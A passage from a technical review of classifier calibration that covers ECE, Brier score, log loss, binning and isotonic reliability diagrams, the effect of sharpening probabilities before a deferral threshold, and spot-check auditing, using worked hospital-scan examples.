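In this example, leakage also damages calibration, because all the birds given 0.90 have stripes. But calibrated concepts can leak too. For example, a set of 200 photographs might show 100 owls and 100 songbirds, with the concept "has a leg ring" applying to 40% of each. A hundred of the photographs were taken at night and are too dark to show the ring, so the network gives them all 0.4, which is perfectly calibrated. It identifies the ring perfectly in the hundred taken by day. If 90 of the night photographs show owls and 90 of the day photographs show songbirds, the second part can treat 0.4 as a sign of an owl and be right 90% of the time. With only the true ring status, it would be right 50% of the time.

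Rounding reduces this leakage but does not eliminate it. All the night photographs now get a 0, as do the 60 daytime photographs of birds without a ring. Of these 160 photographs, 96 show owls, and of the 40 with a 1, 36 show songbirds. The second part can still be right 66% of the time, because the rounding errors all occur at night. Replacing each probability with a random 0 or 1, where the chance of a 1 equals that probability, would remove the leakage in this example, because 40% of both night and day photographs would then get a 1.

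Hard concepts also discard uncertainty. Suppose a disease affects 80% of patients with a certain shadow on their scan and 10% of those without it, and the rest of the scan adds no information about the disease once the shadow's presence or absence is known. If the network gives the shadow a calibrated probability of 0.45, the patient's risk is 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 41.5%. Rounding 0.45 down to 0 gives a risk of 10%. At a shadow probability of 0.55, the correct risk is 48.5%, but rounding gives 80%. Rounding therefore widens the gap between the two risk estimates from 7 to 70 percentage points and makes both too extreme.

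Those figures assume that the second part learned from scans with correctly labelled shadows. If it learns from the rounded predictions instead, it can adjust to the average rate of disease among patients with a 0 and among those with a 1. That restores calibration on average, but the model still loses resolution, because patients with shadow probabilities of 0.01 and 0.45 get the same risk.

Accuracy on the final label does not show whether the concept probabilities are calibrated. If the first part halves every concept probability, the second part can learn to double them, and the final predictions stay the same. But a person who reads the concept probabilities sees the wrong numbers, and anyone who corrects one to 1 gives the second part a value that was absent from its training. Checking calibration therefore requires comparing the concept probabilities with labelled concepts, as it does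 for a probe that reads concepts from a model's internal activations.

Iofinova and colleagues came close to such a check, since their 40 attributes resemble a layer of named concepts and they measured ECE on the attributes directly. The full network's ECE was 5.4%, so such probabilities can be noticeably miscalibrated even when nothing encourages leakage. Their network did not go on to predict a further label from the attributes, so the experiment does not measure how much worse calibration becomes when the concepts also carry information about a model's final answer.

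## How the measures behave when outputs are extreme

Sharpening moves most confidences close to 1, where the usual measures are harder to interpret. For an accurate classifier, ECE and the Brier score are then close to zero whether or not its confidence is useful. Log loss can become infinite from a single wrong prediction made with confidence 1.

### A classifier that is always certain

A classifier that is right on 99% of cases and always reports a confidence of 1.0 has an ECE of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or 1%. This is slightly better than the 1.26% that Guo and colleagues' ResNet reached after temperature scaling. But the classifier's confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so nobody can use it to find the errors.

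Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 to every answer and 99% of its answers are right. If the event is "the answer is right", Murphy's decomposition puts all the cases in one group. Reliability is (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001, resolution is 0, and uncertainty is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.0100, and 99% of it is uncertainty, which depends only on accuracy.

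The table compares this classifier with three others that are also right 99% of the time. The two classifiers that use two confidence values assign the lower value to 10% of cases, and all their errors are among those cases.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | Resolution | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0 | infinite | 0.50 |
| Always 0.99 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.50 |
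| 0.9 or 1.0 | 0 | 0.0090 | 0.0009 | 0.033 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 or 0.9999 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 | 0.069 | 0.95 |

The top and bottom rows have almost the same ECE and Brier score. But if a reviewer rechecks the least confident tenth of the cases, she will find every error made by the classifier that reports 0.999 or 0.9999. With the classifier that always reports 1.0, she has to pick a tenth of the cases at random, so she will find only about a tenth of the errors.

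ECE also understates how overconfident the bottom classifier is. When the classifier assigns a probability of 0.999, it is wrong 10% of the time, a hundred times the error rate that probability implies. Comparing log loss with average entropy shows the overconfidence much more clearly, because the log loss of 0.069 is about 40 times the entropy of 0.0017. Lane lists log loss minus average entropy as the entropic calibration difference, which is positive for overconfident models and negative for underconfident ones.

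Lane points out that Murphy's decomposition is useless without bins when every confidence is different. Each case is then its own group, so every observed frequency is 0 or 1, resolution equals uncertainty, and reliability equals the whole Brier score. The decomposition therefore depends on the choice of groups, as ECE does.

### The cost of one confident error

The Brier score and log loss treat a confident error very differently.

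| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier penalty for a wrong answer is already near its maximum at a confidence of 0.99, so raising the confidence further barely increases it. If answers are right 99% of the time, reporting 0.9999 instead of 0.99 raises the expected Brier score by 1% and the expected log loss by 65%. Log loss is therefore the better score when it matters whether an error rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

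Log loss is also more fragile. Lane warns that single cases can dominate it, which is a serious problem when some of the test labels are wrong. Suppose a model never makes a mistake and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9999, so its log loss is 0.0001. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, its measured log loss rises to 0.046. It also appears to be right only 99.5% of the time, so any probability it reports above 0.995 looks overconfident.

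To avoid infinite values, software often clips probabilities before scoring them, which means replacing anything below a small limit ε with ε and anything above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. The limit can decide which model wins. For the classifier that always reports 1.0, the log loss after clipping is

- 0.056 with ε = 0.01,
- 0.070 with ε = 0.001,
- 0.161 with ε = 10⁻⁷, and
- 0.345 with ε = 10⁻¹⁵.

A less accurate rival that is right 98% of the time and always reports 0.98 has a log loss of 0.098 at all four limits. The always-certain classifier has a lower log loss than this rival at ε = 0.001 but a higher one at ε = 10⁻⁷, and the order changes at an ε of about 1 in 18,000. Because the ranking depends on the limit, a comparison of log losses means little here unless the researchers state the limit and how many cases it affected. If the scoring software clips at 0.01, it recalibrates the always-certain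 classifier perfectly.

### Binning crowded predictions

With ten bins of equal width, every confidence above 0.9 goes into the top bin. A sharpened model may put 95% of its predictions there, and they appear on the reliability diagram as a single point in the corner. The other points are based on the remaining 5% of predictions, so those from nearly empty bins vary a lot by chance. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues note in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that one or two bins typically account for most of a network's ECE.

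Errors can also cancel inside the crowded bin. Suppose a model makes half its predictions at 0.990 confidence and gets 99.9% of them right, and makes the other half at 0.999 and gets 99.0% right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.9945, so ECE is 0, although the predictions at 0.999 are wrong ten times as often as that confidence implies. Nixon and colleagues construct an even worse case in the middle of the scale, with 450 predictions at 0.52 that are all wrong and 550 at 0.58 that are all right. The ECE is 0.003, but confidence differs from accuracy by at least 0.42 in each group.

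Calibration errors can cancel within a bin only if some predictions are too high and others too low. A classifier that always reports 1.0 can never be underconfident, so if it is right 99% of the time, its ECE is 0.01 for any choice of bins.

Equal-count bins all hold the same number of predictions, so they divide the crowded end finely. Two such bins would separate the predictions at 0.990 from those at 0.999 and give the correct calibration error of 0.009. At the sparse end, however, one bin might run from 0.5 to 0.97 and mix very different predictions. Ties cause another problem. If 40% of the predictions are exactly 1.0, some bin edges must fall among identical values, and the order of the cases in the file may decide which bin each one joins.

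Nixon and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They varied five things:

- whether bins have equal widths or equal counts,
- whether the measure covers only the top class or all classes,
- whether it pools the classes or treats each one separately,
- whether it includes probabilities below 0.01, and
- whether it averages absolute or squared gaps.

One study used 32 calibration measures to rank eight recalibration methods on a CIFAR-10 network. Temperature scaling ranked first by standard ECE but fell to fifth when the only change was a switch to equal-count bins.

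They recommend equal-count bins because the rankings depended less on the number of bins than with equal-width bins. Between 10 and 50 bins, the average rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) was 0.59 with equal counts and 0.37 with equal widths. This is evidence that equal-count rankings are more stable, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate, because the network's true calibration error was unknown. They also tested how well different measures agreed about ten models. Measures with equal-width bins agreed slightly better on all three datasets, for example 0.58 against 0.51 on CIFAR-10.

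### Smoothed diagrams

Newer methods replace bins with a curve. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, estimate the accuracy at a given confidence by averaging the outcomes of all cases, weighted by a bell curve centered on that confidence. Near a confidence of 1, part of the bell curve would extend past 1, so they fold that part back to avoid biasing the estimate there.

The width of the bell determines how much detail remains after smoothing. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the width that equals the calibration error it produces, so the user doesn't have to choose one. They prove that the resulting measure changes gradually when predictions change slightly, while ordinary ECE can jump.

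For the classifier that always reports 1.0, the smoothed error is also 0.01, because every case has the same confidence and smoothing has no effect. For the model with opposite errors at 0.990 and 0.999, it is about 0.005. This is better than the 0 from ten equal-width bins, but the errors still partly cancel because the bell-shaped kernel is wide enough to blend the two groups.

When errors near 0 and 1 are especially important, Błasiok and Nakkiran suggest measuring distance in logits. On that scale, 0.99 and 0.9999 are about as far apart as 0.5 and 0.99. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) takes a related approach and reports that ordinary binned ECE stays close to its logit-smoothed version. Neither method can place a stored confidence of exactly 1 on the scale, because it has no finite logit.

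Smoothed and binned diagrams often agree, but they may not when outputs crowd near 0 or 1. In *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), the two mostly agreed at a smoothing width of 0.1, but a curve that wide would blend everything between 0.9 and 1. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that smoothed diagrams do not show sharpness, which made it hard to compare two recalibration methods that differed in sharpness.

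In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021) smooth the bins by letting a prediction belong partly to several neighbouring bins. Their main aim was a calibration error that a network can be trained on. Ordinary bins do not allow this because small changes in confidence usually leave every case in the same bin.

### Isotonic diagrams

An isotonic diagram derives its bins from the data, assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The method sorts the predictions by confidence and merges neighbouring groups whenever the less confident group is right more often. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at each of the confidences 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and gets 94, 98, 96 and 99 of them right. The 0.97 group is right more often than the 0.98 group, so the two merge into one with an accuracy of 97%. The diagram then shows accuracies of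 94%, 97%, 97% and 99%.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, proposed the isotonic curve after finding that ordinary binned diagrams can be unstable. Diagrams of the same 86 daily rain forecasts from Niamey, Niger, looked very different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. In simulations with calibrated forecasts, the isotonic curve was closer to the truth than every kind of binning they tried, at every sample size. Its advantage was largest when the forecasts took many distinct values and were unevenly spread, as sharpened outputs usually are.

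The same curve gives a version of Murphy's decomposition that is exact even when all the forecasts differ. It splits any proper score into miscalibration, discrimination (the counterpart of resolution) and uncertainty. A leading European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266 on the Niamey data, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. Miscalibration added 0.066 to the score and discrimination subtracted 0.044, so the forecasts contained some information. Recalibrating them on the same days would have lowered the score to 0.200.

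Long flat sections in the diagram indicate weak discrimination, but they can also hide a reversal. The model that is right more often at 0.990 than at 0.999 gets a flat line at 0.9945, which wrongly suggests that its confidence carries no information. Silva Filho and colleagues likewise note that isotonic recalibration gives suboptimal results when accuracy does not rise steadily with confidence. At the top end, if the 200 most confident predictions all happen to be right, the curve puts their accuracy at exactly 1, which 200 cases cannot establish.

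Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, show that computing ECE is mathematically equivalent to fitting a recalibration map to the test data, with one straight piece per bin. Researchers can therefore choose the number of bins by cross-validation, or fit another kind of map and measure its distance from the diagonal. In their experiments, isotonic curves and Platt scaling were usually closer to the true map than bins were. One of their own maps consists of straight lines on logit axes, which spread out the predictions crowded near 0 and 1.

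### How many cases an extreme claim needs

When errors are rare, checking calibration takes many cases, whatever diagram is used. If a model's true error rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 cases. Supporting a claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no errors, about 4,700 with one error, or about 6,300 with two. For an error rate below 0.01%, it takes about ten times as many cases.

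The cases must come from the confidence range in question. A test set of 10,000 images can't support a claim about confidences above 0.999 if only 500 of the images received confidences that high. A model's true error rate must also be well below the claimed rate for the model to have a good chance of passing. With a true error rate of 0.05%, it would get through 3,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time.

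Refuting an extreme claim takes far less data than confirming one. If predictions made with 0.9999 confidence are calibrated, a set of 1,000 should contain two or more errors only about 0.5% of the time. Two errors in 1,000 are therefore strong evidence of overconfidence, if the labels are correct.

Dimitriadis and colleagues show the sampling uncertainty in a reliability diagram with a consistency band. They simulate outcomes as if the forecasts were calibrated, redraw the curve many times, and shade the range that covers, for example, 90% of the results at each forecast value. With 100 predictions at 0.99, a calibrated model makes no errors 37% of the time and three or more 8% of the time, so an observed accuracy from 97% to 100% is unsurprising. The outcomes are simulated independently, so the band is too narrow when cases are correlated, as with near-duplicate images or many questions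 about one document.

Comparing two models on the same cases removes much of the noise. On 10,000 cases, the Brier score of the always-certain classifier has a standard error of about 0.001, which is as large as the amount by which it does worse than the classifier that reports 0.9 or 1.0. If both classifiers make the same errors, the standard error of the difference between their scores is only about 0.0002.

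### When rounding produces exactly 1

A model can also report 1.0 because its true output is so close to 1 that the number format rounds it up. The table shows when this happens in three common formats. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format designed for neural networks, with a wider range than half precision but fewer significant digits.

| Format | Highest value below 1 | Logit above which the probability rounds to 1 |
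|---|---|---|
| Bfloat16 (16-bit) | 0.9961 | 6.2 |
| Half precision (16-bit) | 0.9995 | 8.3 |
| Single precision (32-bit) | 0.99999994 | 17.3 |

These limits assume that the computer rounds only the final probability. If it also rounds each step of the sigmoid formula to the same format, the output reaches 1 at a logit about 0.7 lower. With several classes, the relevant logit is the log odds of the top class against all the others combined.

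In bfloat16, the only values between 0.99 and 1 are about 0.992 and 0.996. Confidences of 0.999 and 0.999999 both round to 1, so their ranking is lost. Sharpening makes this more common. With a = 2, which doubles the logit, every confidence above about 0.985 rounds to exactly 1 in half precision (float16) because its new logit exceeds 8.3.

Floating-point formats represent numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. Half precision can store an error probability of 0.00001, but it rounds a confidence of 0.99999 to 1. Developers can avoid this rounding by storing the logit or the probability of being wrong. They can also compute log loss directly from the logit z, as ln(1 + e^z) for a wrong answer. At z = 20 this gives a loss of about 20, whereas rounding the probability to single precision first gives infinity. Clipping does not always prevent this, because a limit such as 1 − 10⁻¹⁵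 also rounds to 1 in single precision.

### What to report for sharpened outputs

A minimal report on sharpened outputs would contain:

- The number of cases and errors at confidences above 0.99, above 0.999 and at exactly 1.0. These counts need no bins, and they show how extreme a claim the data can support.
- Log loss computed from the logits, together with average entropy. A log loss far above the entropy reveals overconfidence that a small ECE can hide. If the researchers clipped any probabilities, they should give the limit and the number of cases affected.
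- The Brier score, split into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. An accurate classifier gets a low Brier score even if its confidence is useless, and the discrimination term exposes this.
- An isotonic or equal-count reliability diagram with a consistency band, a histogram of the predictions and a horizontal axis in logits. The logit axis separates the crowded confidences, and the band shows which gaps could be due to chance. Predictions at exactly 1.0 need a separate point.
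- The same results before sharpening, on the same cases. Without them, readers cannot tell whether sharpening caused the miscalibration or reduced it.
- The numerical format of the stored probabilities. Ties at 1.0 may come from rounding, in which case the original logits could still separate the cases.

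## Whether a threshold hides miscalibration

Many systems never show their probabilities to anyone. They compare the confidence in each answer with a cut-off, accept the answers above it and send the rest to a person, a practice known as deferral. One worry about sharpening is that this arrangement conceals overconfidence. The argument has four premises:

1. Some step makes the scores more extreme than the observed frequencies warrant.
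2. Developers evaluate the system on its decisions or its ranking, using accuracy, AUROC or F1 (a score that combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged).
3. Someone relies on the numerical confidence, or on a fixed cut-off such as 0.95.
4. People seldom check the outcomes of accepted cases.

If all four premises are true, the miscalibration goes unnoticed and errors pass without review. Each premise is true of only some systems.

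### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that a system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports this trade-off for its own model, which chooses between listed answers, on a sample from a public leaderboard. The model was wrong on 18.5% of all questions. A cut-off of 0.8 gave 68% coverage and 5.0% selective risk, and a cut-off of 0.9 gave 56% coverage and 2.6% selective risk.

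To see how sharpening changes these numbers, suppose a hospital's software answers a yes-or-no question about 1,000 scans with perfectly calibrated confidence. The scans include the two groups from the earlier example, on which the software is right 60% and 90% of the time, and a larger group of easy scans.

| Scans | Errors | Calibrated confidence | Confidence after sharpening, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
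| 100 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.692 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| 600 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

An unreviewed error costs the hospital 20 times as much as a radiologist's review of one scan. Accepting an answer is therefore cheaper on average than reviewing it when its confidence is above 0.95, so the hospital sets its cut-off there. It assumes that radiologists correct every error they see.

| | Calibrated | Sharpened |
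|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| AUROC of confidence (right against wrong answers) | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.042 |
| Coverage | 60% | 90% |
| Selective risk | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Errors that pass | 6 | 36 |
| Errors expected from the stated confidence | 6 | 3.7 |
| Total cost, in reviews | 520 | 820 |

Sharpening makes the system 58% more expensive, but the hospital may think the system has improved. The radiologists' workload falls from 400 scans to 100, accuracy and AUROC stay the same, and the stated confidence implies fewer than four errors among the accepted answers.

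### When the scores are not too extreme

The example starts from calibrated scores, but many models are not calibrated. If the software had been underconfident, with confidences of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.91 for the same three groups, a cut-off of 0.95 would have sent all 1,000 scans to the radiologists, at a cost of 1,000 reviews. Sharpening with a = 2 would then have corrected the confidences and lowered the cost to 520.

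The averaged o3 forecasts and the ConvNeXt image model from earlier sections both needed sharpening, which is a serious objection to any general claim that sharpening before a threshold is harmful. Whether it does harm depends on whether confidence exceeds accuracy near the cut-off after the last step.

### Why accuracy and AUROC stay the same

The power transformation keeps every yes-or-no probability on the same side of 0.5 and preserves the order of the cases, so accuracy and F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 do not change, and neither does AUROC. It also preserves the order of the confidences, so the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones stays the same. With three or more classes, sharpening can reorder cases by confidence, so this second AUROC may change slightly.

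These results apply only to decisions at 0.5 and to ranking. If the hospital ran the sharpened software on a fully labelled test set and counted errors among predictions above 0.95, it would find a selective risk of 4.0%, up from 1.0% before sharpening. The problem stays hidden only if the evaluation omits the deployed system's cut-off.

Some evaluations measure calibration directly. The Hugging Face Decision Index, the leaderboard in Allahyar and colleagues' paper, publishes each model's ECE. For six models, the paper also lists the share of all answers that were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.95, which ranged from 0.25% to 2.65%. The model with the lowest share had an ECE of 4.4%, while Allahyar and colleagues' own model had a lower ECE (2.0%) but a higher share (0.72%). A published ECE therefore makes miscalibration harder to overlook, but it is a poor guide to how many errors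 will pass a high cut-off.

### What a fixed cut-off means after sharpening

A cut-off of 0.95 applied to sharpened scores accepts the same cases as a lower cut-off applied to the original scores. If sharpening raises the odds to the power a, the odds at the lower cut-off are the odds at 0.95, which are 0.95/0.05 = 19, raised to the power 1/a. With a = 2, this gives odds of 4.36, or a probability of 0.813.

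| Fixed cut-off | Equivalent before sharpening, a = 1.5 | a = 2 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.812 | 0.750 | 0.634 |
| 0.95 | 0.877 | 0.813 | 0.676 |
| 0.99 | 0.955 | 0.909 | 0.759 |

If the original scores were calibrated, an answer that just passes the 0.95 cut-off after sharpening with a = 2 has a 19% chance of being wrong, instead of 5%. The hospital's middle group has an error rate of 10%, but sharpening lowers its stated error rate to about 1.2%, so the group passes the cut-off and the radiologists never see it.

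The leaderboard figures give a rough idea of the effect on a real model. If every question had two possible answers, sharpening with a = 2 would turn a confidence of 0.75 into 0.9. A user with a cut-off of 0.9 would then accept between 68% and 76% of the answers, and 5% to 8% of those would be wrong. Without sharpening, 2.6% of the answers accepted at the same cut-off are wrong.

People who read the confidence without applying a formal cut-off have a similar problem. A radiologist may reasonably spend less time on an answer marked "98.8%" than if it were marked "90%".

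### Cut-offs that do not depend on the scale

Many systems review a fixed share of their cases, starting with the least confident, and sharpening does not change which cases those are. If the hospital always reviews the least confident tenth of its scans, it reviews the same 100 scans before and after sharpening, and 36 errors pass unreviewed either way. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) note in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that any recalibration that preserves the order of the confidences accepts the same cases at a given coverage, so selective risk at that coverage cannot change. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) likewise evaluates deferral by how well confidence ranks cases by likely correctness.

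Rabanser and Papernot also tested three networks on CIFAR-100. They measured how far each fell short of an ideal ranking, in which the system accepts every right answer before any wrong one. Temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left this shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it the most, because averaging can change which cases rank highest.

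A cut-off fitted to labelled outcomes is just as robust. Suppose the hospital wants as much coverage as possible with a selective risk of at most 2%. On the sharpened scores, accepting the scans at 0.9999 gives a risk of 1.0%, and adding those at 0.988 raises it to 4.0%. The hospital would set the cut-off between those two scores and, whatever the value of a, accept the same 600 scans that a cut-off of 0.95 accepted on the original scores.

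For systems like these, the argument that a threshold hides miscalibration fails even if the scores are badly overconfident. But each kind of rule depends on its own conditions.

Fitting a cut-off requires enough labelled cases. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) compares a naive rule, which picks the loosest cut-off whose observed error rate is within a set limit, with rules that require an upper confidence bound on the error rate to be within that limit. Suppose a cut-off accepts 100 labelled cases and one is wrong. The observed error rate of 1% is within a 2% limit, but the 95% upper bound is 4.7%. If the developers tried 100 different cut-offs, a standard correction for the search raises the bound to 9.6%. Developers with few labels may instead take the predicted probabilities at face value, in which case miscalibration matters again.

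A fitted cut-off is right only for cases like those used to fit it. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, selective accuracy fell further below the ideal as image corruption became more severe. Reviewing a fixed share of cases can let more errors through when the cases become harder. If a new scanner produced 500 scans in the hospital's middle group and only 400 easy ones, the radiologists would still review 100 scans, but the number of errors that get through would rise from 36 to 54. Calibrated confidences would predict all 54, showing that 100 reviews were too few, whereas the sharpened ones would predict about six.

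Scores rounded to exactly 1 are tied, so a rule that has to choose between them chooses arbitrarily. Rabanser and Papernot advise against recalibrating with histogram binning for deferral because it also creates ties, by giving every case in a bin the same confidence.

Sharpening finished probabilities with a fixed formula changes only their scale, but training can also change which cases rank highest. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, RLVR made a language model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reviewing the least confident tenth of answers then catches fewer errors, and no order-preserving recalibration can repair the ranking. Measuring the AUROC of confidence reveals this damage, but not a change of scale alone.

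### Two studies of recalibration and deferral

Two papers seem to conflict on whether calibration matters for deferral. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) found that temperature scaling did not improve deferral for a network that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction*, Chhetri, Baitullah and Das (2026) argued that temperature scaling made confidence more reliable for deciding which cases to defer.

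Maganti's network classifies every pixel as vessel or background and defers the most uncertain pixels to a person. He measured uncertainty as disagreement between several predictions for the same image. One method made 30 predictions with random parts of the network switched off, and the other made six predictions on flipped and rotated copies of the image. Selective risk was about 6.5% without deferral. Deferring the most uncertain quarter of the pixels in each image reduced it to 3.8% with the first method and 1.3% with the second. The second method did better because it ranked the pixels better, with an AUROC for detecting errors of 0.881, compared with 0.722 for the first.

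Temperature scaling could not change either AUROC, because the temperature was applied to the predicted probability and the ranking came from the disagreement between predictions. ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.043 with the first method and from 0.035 to 0.039 with the second. Another passage in the paper gives smaller changes, so the safest reading is that recalibration had little effect on ECE, which was already low. Maganti fitted the temperatures on only four images and tested them on 20.

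He goes further and argues that good calibration conflicts with good deferral, which requires errors to be concentrated among uncertain cases. He mistakenly claims that calibration requires errors to be spread across confidence levels. The hospital's original scores are perfectly calibrated, yet more than half of the errors are in the least confident tenth of the scans.

His warning about confident errors is better founded. If the network misses a thin vessel and consistently predicts that the pixel is background, the pixel has low uncertainty and passes without review. Recalibration that preserves the ranking cannot change this. The ranking also became less useful when he added mild noise and blur to the images. Deferral then cut the error rate by only 7.9%, compared with 45.6% on clean images. However, the AUROC for detecting errors was almost as high on photographs from two other collections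 as on the original one, so new data does not always make the ranking worse.

Chhetri and colleagues classified 4,781 Texas crash records into three severity classes: no injury, minor or moderate injury, and severe or fatal injury. Temperature scaling changed none of the classifications but reduced ECE from 0.089 to 0.033 and the Brier score from 0.535 to 0.520. When they then deferred the least confident 20% of records, the average F1 over the three classes rose from 0.522 to 0.560 on the remaining records.

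This gain shows that confidence carried some information about errors, but not that calibration helped. Chhetri and colleagues deferred a fixed share of the records and did not repeat the test with uncalibrated confidence. With three classes, calibration could slightly change the ranking of records by confidence, but uncalibrated confidence would probably have selected nearly the same records.

Deferral also did little to help the model catch severe crashes, the most important cases. The model missed 61.6% of severe crashes at full coverage and 63.2% of those it still classified at 80% coverage. The deferred fifth of the records contained 16 of the 73 severe crashes, or 22%, about what a random fifth would contain. Chhetri and colleagues did not evaluate how reviewers would judge the deferred records.

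The two results are compatible. Temperature scaling corrected the confidence values in the crash study because their error was sizeable, while those in the segmentation study had almost no error to correct. It could do little for deferral in either study because the deferral rules relied mainly on ranking or on cut-offs fitted to labelled data. Neither study applied the same fixed probability cut-off before and after recalibration, which is the case where calibration should matter most.

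### Who checks the accepted cases

Errors above the cut-off can stay hidden only while nobody learns the outcomes of accepted cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. It arises when only some patients receive the test that establishes whether they have a disease. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially bias estimates of its performance. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

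Deferral also creates selective labels. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that receive a human label only when they escalate a case. The escalated cases can differ from future ones, and updating the model can invalidate earlier safety checks.

In the hospital, sharpening also removes some of the evidence of overconfidence. With the calibrated scores, radiologists reviewed the 300 scans in the middle group and could see that the software was wrong on one in ten. After sharpening, those scans pass the threshold without review, and the hospital learns the outcomes of only the 100 hardest scans.

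Those 100 scans still provide a clue to the miscalibration, because the software reports 69% confidence on them but is right on only 60%. One batch of 100 is too small to rule out chance, but several batches would be enough, and a temperature fitted to them would come out at 2, the correct value for all three groups. This works only because the same formula distorted every score. If a model is overconfident only above the cut-off, the reviewed cases contain no sign of it.

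Reviewing more texts below the cut-off does not correct errors in the texts accepted above it. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) tested a system that estimates a dollar total from administrative texts, using machine labels for the texts it accepts and human readers for the rest. Even when people read every remaining text, the estimate was still typically off by $0.19 billion at the looser of two error tolerances, and all of that error came from the accepted texts.

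How often operators or users learn the outcomes of a model's decisions depends on the application. A bank that approves loans on a model's advice eventually learns which borrowers default, but never whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If a spam filter deletes mail without notice, the recipient may never know that a wanted message existed. These studies do not establish how often operators check accepted cases.

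### Random spot checks

Operators can get the missing evidence by reviewing a random sample of accepted cases. If the hospital checked 45 (5%) of the 900 scans that its sharpened software accepts, it would have an 84% chance of finding at least one error. If the stated confidence were correct, the chance would be only 17%. After ten such batches, the hospital should have found about 18 errors, rather than the two or so that the stated confidence implies.

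Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use spot checks to adjust the cut-off continuously. Their simplest method works as follows:

1. The user chooses α, the share of all errors that may escape review, and γ, the probability of checking a case above the cut-off.
2. A person reviews every case below the cut-off and each case above it with probability γ.
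3. If ordinary review below the cut-off finds an error, the cut-off falls by ηα, where η is a step size.
4. If a spot check finds an error, the cut-off rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ.

With α = 10% and γ = 5%, an error found in a spot check moves the cut-off 170 times as far as an error found below the cut-off. The large step makes up for the errors that spot checks miss, because with γ = 5% they find only one in 20 of the errors above the cut-off.

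Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape review differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where n is the expected number of errors. With η = γ = 0.05 and 1,000 errors, the difference is at most 4 percentage points. The proof doesn't assume that scores are calibrated, so it covers sharpened scores, and it allows the data to change over time. However, it assumes that reviewers are always right, and the bound is loose when errors are rare. It also bounds the share of errors that escape, not selective risk. In the hospital, 36 of the 76 errors (47%) escape after sharpening, although selective risk is only 4.0%.

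Meeting this guarantee requires more review when the confidence scores are poor. If every confidence were exactly 1, the method could meet its target only by alternating between full review and spot checks alone. Gibbs and colleagues recalibrated the scores as audit results came in, which reduced the amount of review in most of their experiments. One plausible reason is that the cut-off is hard to adjust when scores are crowded near 1, because a small step can move it past a large share of the cases.

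### The claim that survives

Sharpening probabilities before applying a threshold can hide miscalibration when someone chose the cut-off by taking the confidence at face value, but it does not do so in general. If the scores near that cut-off are overconfident, more errors pass than the user intended, and accuracy at 0.5, F1 and AUROC do not reveal this. To find the extra errors, someone has to test labelled cases at the deployed cut-off or sample the cases it accepts.

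AUROC misses the miscalibration whether or not the system has a threshold. A fixed threshold turns miscalibrated probabilities into wrong decisions, and deferral then limits which outcomes people see. The arithmetic is certain, but no one has yet measured how much this matters in practice. A direct test would label a random sample of the cases accepted by a deployed system with a fixed threshold, then compare the number of errors with the number implied by the system's confidence.

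## Confidence in guard models, probes, judges and human review

Developers of AI systems use confidence to decide which texts to block, which outputs to investigate and which judgements to pass to a stronger model or a person. Researchers have often found overconfidence in these systems. Most of their studies test finished models, so they can show miscalibration but not that sharpening caused it. A causal test has to change how extreme the probabilities are and nothing else. Of the studies below, only the one on activation oracles does this directly.

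### Guard models

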